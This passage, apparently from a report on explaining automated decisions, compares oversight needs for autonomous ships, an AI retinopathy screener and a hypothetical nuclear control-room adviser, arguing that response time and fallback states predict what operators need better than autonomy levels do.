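Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a remote centre would probably need less than a minute to respond. This estimate is rough because it relies partly on experiments with car drivers. They suggest allowing about 20 minutes if the crew are asleep and nobody ashore is on duty. In that time, two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would close a gap of 10 nautical miles. A good radar may well detect a large ship at that distance, but a small fishing boat could be much harder to detect.

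If the ship leaves the conditions its designers and operators prepared for, it must enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm while it recovers. Holding position might work in open water, but a ship without engine power can drift onto rocks. The IMO therefore requires designers to assess the risks of each fallback state, and may expect the ship to have several independent ones. The ship must also be able to alert its operators when it enters a fallback state.

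The shipping code requires much more explanation than the UN rule for automated lane keeping, under which a takeover request only has to show the driver what to do. A ship's alert should give the operator enough information to understand the situation's consequences and choose a response. Audible alerts should also lead to a display that can show the cause on request.

The IMO also wants software to be explainable "at all stages of its operational life, and for all decision-making processes". Good documentation and training may satisfy much of this requirement, because the code describes the goal as an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. Taken literally, the requirement would be very hard to meet with a neural network. The ship must also keep data for at least 30 days, detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct its automated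 decisions.

People on other ships need information too. Hoem and colleagues describe a proposed live chart that would show which vessels an autonomous ship has detected and what it intends to do. A fishing crew could then see whether the ship had detected their boat, and move out of the way if it hadn't. Like the emergency workers around a robotaxi, this crew is not among the white paper's three audiences, even though they might be best placed to prevent a collision.

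### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or recommend another test in 12 months, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs first.

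In a trial with 900 patients, the device detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 91% of those without it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 of them have the disease. At those rates, the device would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also unnecessarily refer 84 of the 900 people without the disease.

The specialist can correct the 84 unnecessary referrals, and a picture of the suspected damage would help. But nobody reviews the 13 missed cases, because patients with a negative result aren't referred to a specialist. Explaining each negative result would help little, since neither the patient nor the clinic's staff may be able to tell whether the explanation is correct.

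The device has a safe fallback when it detects that a photograph is too poor to analyse, because staff can take another or send the patient to a specialist. When it wrongly reports no disease, the main safeguard is the next test, a year later. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so this delay is less dangerous than it would be for a heart attack, but some patients won't come back on time.

As the white paper predicts for full autonomy, the detailed explanation is most useful to developers and authorities. They can have specialists review a random sample of negative results and look for a pattern in the errors, such as a certain kind of damage that doesn't show up on a particular camera. Patients mainly need to understand the result, the chance that it is wrong and when to return.

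### An AI adviser in a nuclear control room

Suppose an AI in a nuclear power station recommends that operators reduce the flow of emergency cooling water because the reactor system seems to contain too much water. The operators decide whether to follow the advice, which makes this Level 1B in EASA's scheme. They often have more time to decide than a pilot does, because automatic systems can insert the control rods within a few seconds and many plants are designed so that operators don't need to take safety actions during the first 30 minutes of an accident.

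A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Immediately after shutdown, the fuel produces roughly 6% to 7% of its full-power heat, which is about 200 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The safe state is therefore a shut-down reactor with working cooling, and bad advice about the cooling could make the reactor unsafe.

Operators without any AI made a similar mistake at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had commanded it to close. Another instrument misleadingly indicated plenty of water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted.

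An AI adviser that relied on the same instruments could have recommended the same wrong action and faithfully explained that its inputs showed a closed valve and a high water level. To catch the mistake, operators would have needed to know that nobody had measured the valve's position directly and that other readings, such as the temperature beyond the valve, didn't fit. The adviser therefore has to show the evidence against its recommendation as well as the evidence for it.

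Operators have half an hour, so they can check this evidence against independent instruments. In this respect they are more like a doctor reviewing a diagnosis than a driver supervising a car.

### Does the level predict what people need to know?

Rødseth and Wennersberg reject levels of autonomy. They argue that, for a particular task under particular conditions, people either can leave the automation alone or can't. A ship's autopilot can steer unattended on an empty sea, but when other ships are around, an officer has to watch for collisions. If the crew connect the autopilot to a radar that reliably warns them in time, they can leave it alone again. What the officer has to do and know changes each time, even though the autopilot does the same thing throughout.

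One ship can also be at several levels at once. Its fire detection may have to work without people for the whole voyage, while a remote operator steers it through the harbour. The same is true of a driverless metro if people and AI manage its timetable together. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes AI that suggests how to reschedule trains after a disruption, and AI that makes the changes itself while supervisors adjust its priorities. A single level for the whole metro would not distinguish the person who reviews a new timetable from the passenger on the train.

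Defenders of levels can reply that a level was never meant to describe a whole vehicle. SAE's levels apply to the driving feature in use at the time. The IMO's code similarly requires designers to specify who performs and who supervises each autonomous function, and how this changes during a voyage. This answers the objections about mixed and changing levels, as long as companies apply the scale to one function at a time.

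A harder objection is that the level doesn't determine what the person must know. A pilot considering a diversion and a nuclear operator considering a change to the cooling are both at EASA's Level 1B, but they need different evidence and may have very different amounts of time. EASA treats the level as a starting point and requires companies to work out what explanation each output needs. That is sensible, but it means the level determines only a small part of what must be explained.

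The time available is a better guide to how much detail a person can use. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide" for power grid operators, the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect in ten minutes and the remedy takes three, the operator has seven minutes to decide. An operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation has five left to compare alternatives and check the AI's reasons. A driver supervising an automated car may not have time to consider any reasons.

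The table compares the four cases outside aviation on time and fallback.

| Case | Who can intervene, and how quickly | Is there a safe fallback? | What needs explaining during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Control-centre staff, too late for most collisions but in time to manage many emergencies | Usually stopping, but not in a tunnel fire | The state of the train and the emergency, to staff |
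| Autonomous ship | Crew or remote operators, in perhaps one to 20 minutes | Depends on traffic, weather and nearby land | The situation, its consequences and possible responses, with the cause on request |
| Retinopathy screening | A specialist, days or weeks after a referral | Referral if the image is unreadable; otherwise only the next test | The result and next step, to the patient; signs of damage, to the specialist |
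| Nuclear adviser | Control-room operators, often with 30 minutes or more | Shutdown with working cooling | The evidence for and against the advice |

Time and fallback explain these differences better than levels do. The ship's officer and the driver of a handover car are at the same level, but the officer has time to read a fuller explanation. As with cars, the fallback determines how much harm a poor explanation can do. A confusing message to a metro's control centre may only delay a train that can safely stop, but during a tunnel fire it could lead to deaths.

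Neither factor replaces the level entirely. A patient may have months before retinopathy threatens their sight, but that time doesn't help if they have no reason to doubt a negative result. The level indicates whether anyone besides the system could notice an error, and therefore whether anyone reading an explanation could act on it.

The estimate of available time can also be wrong if the system calculates it. A ship's software may predict 20 minutes without incident because it hasn't detected a fishing boat two miles ahead. A shipping company has to show how reliably the ship detects small boats at a distance, and how quickly the crew can respond to an alert, before it lets the crew sleep.
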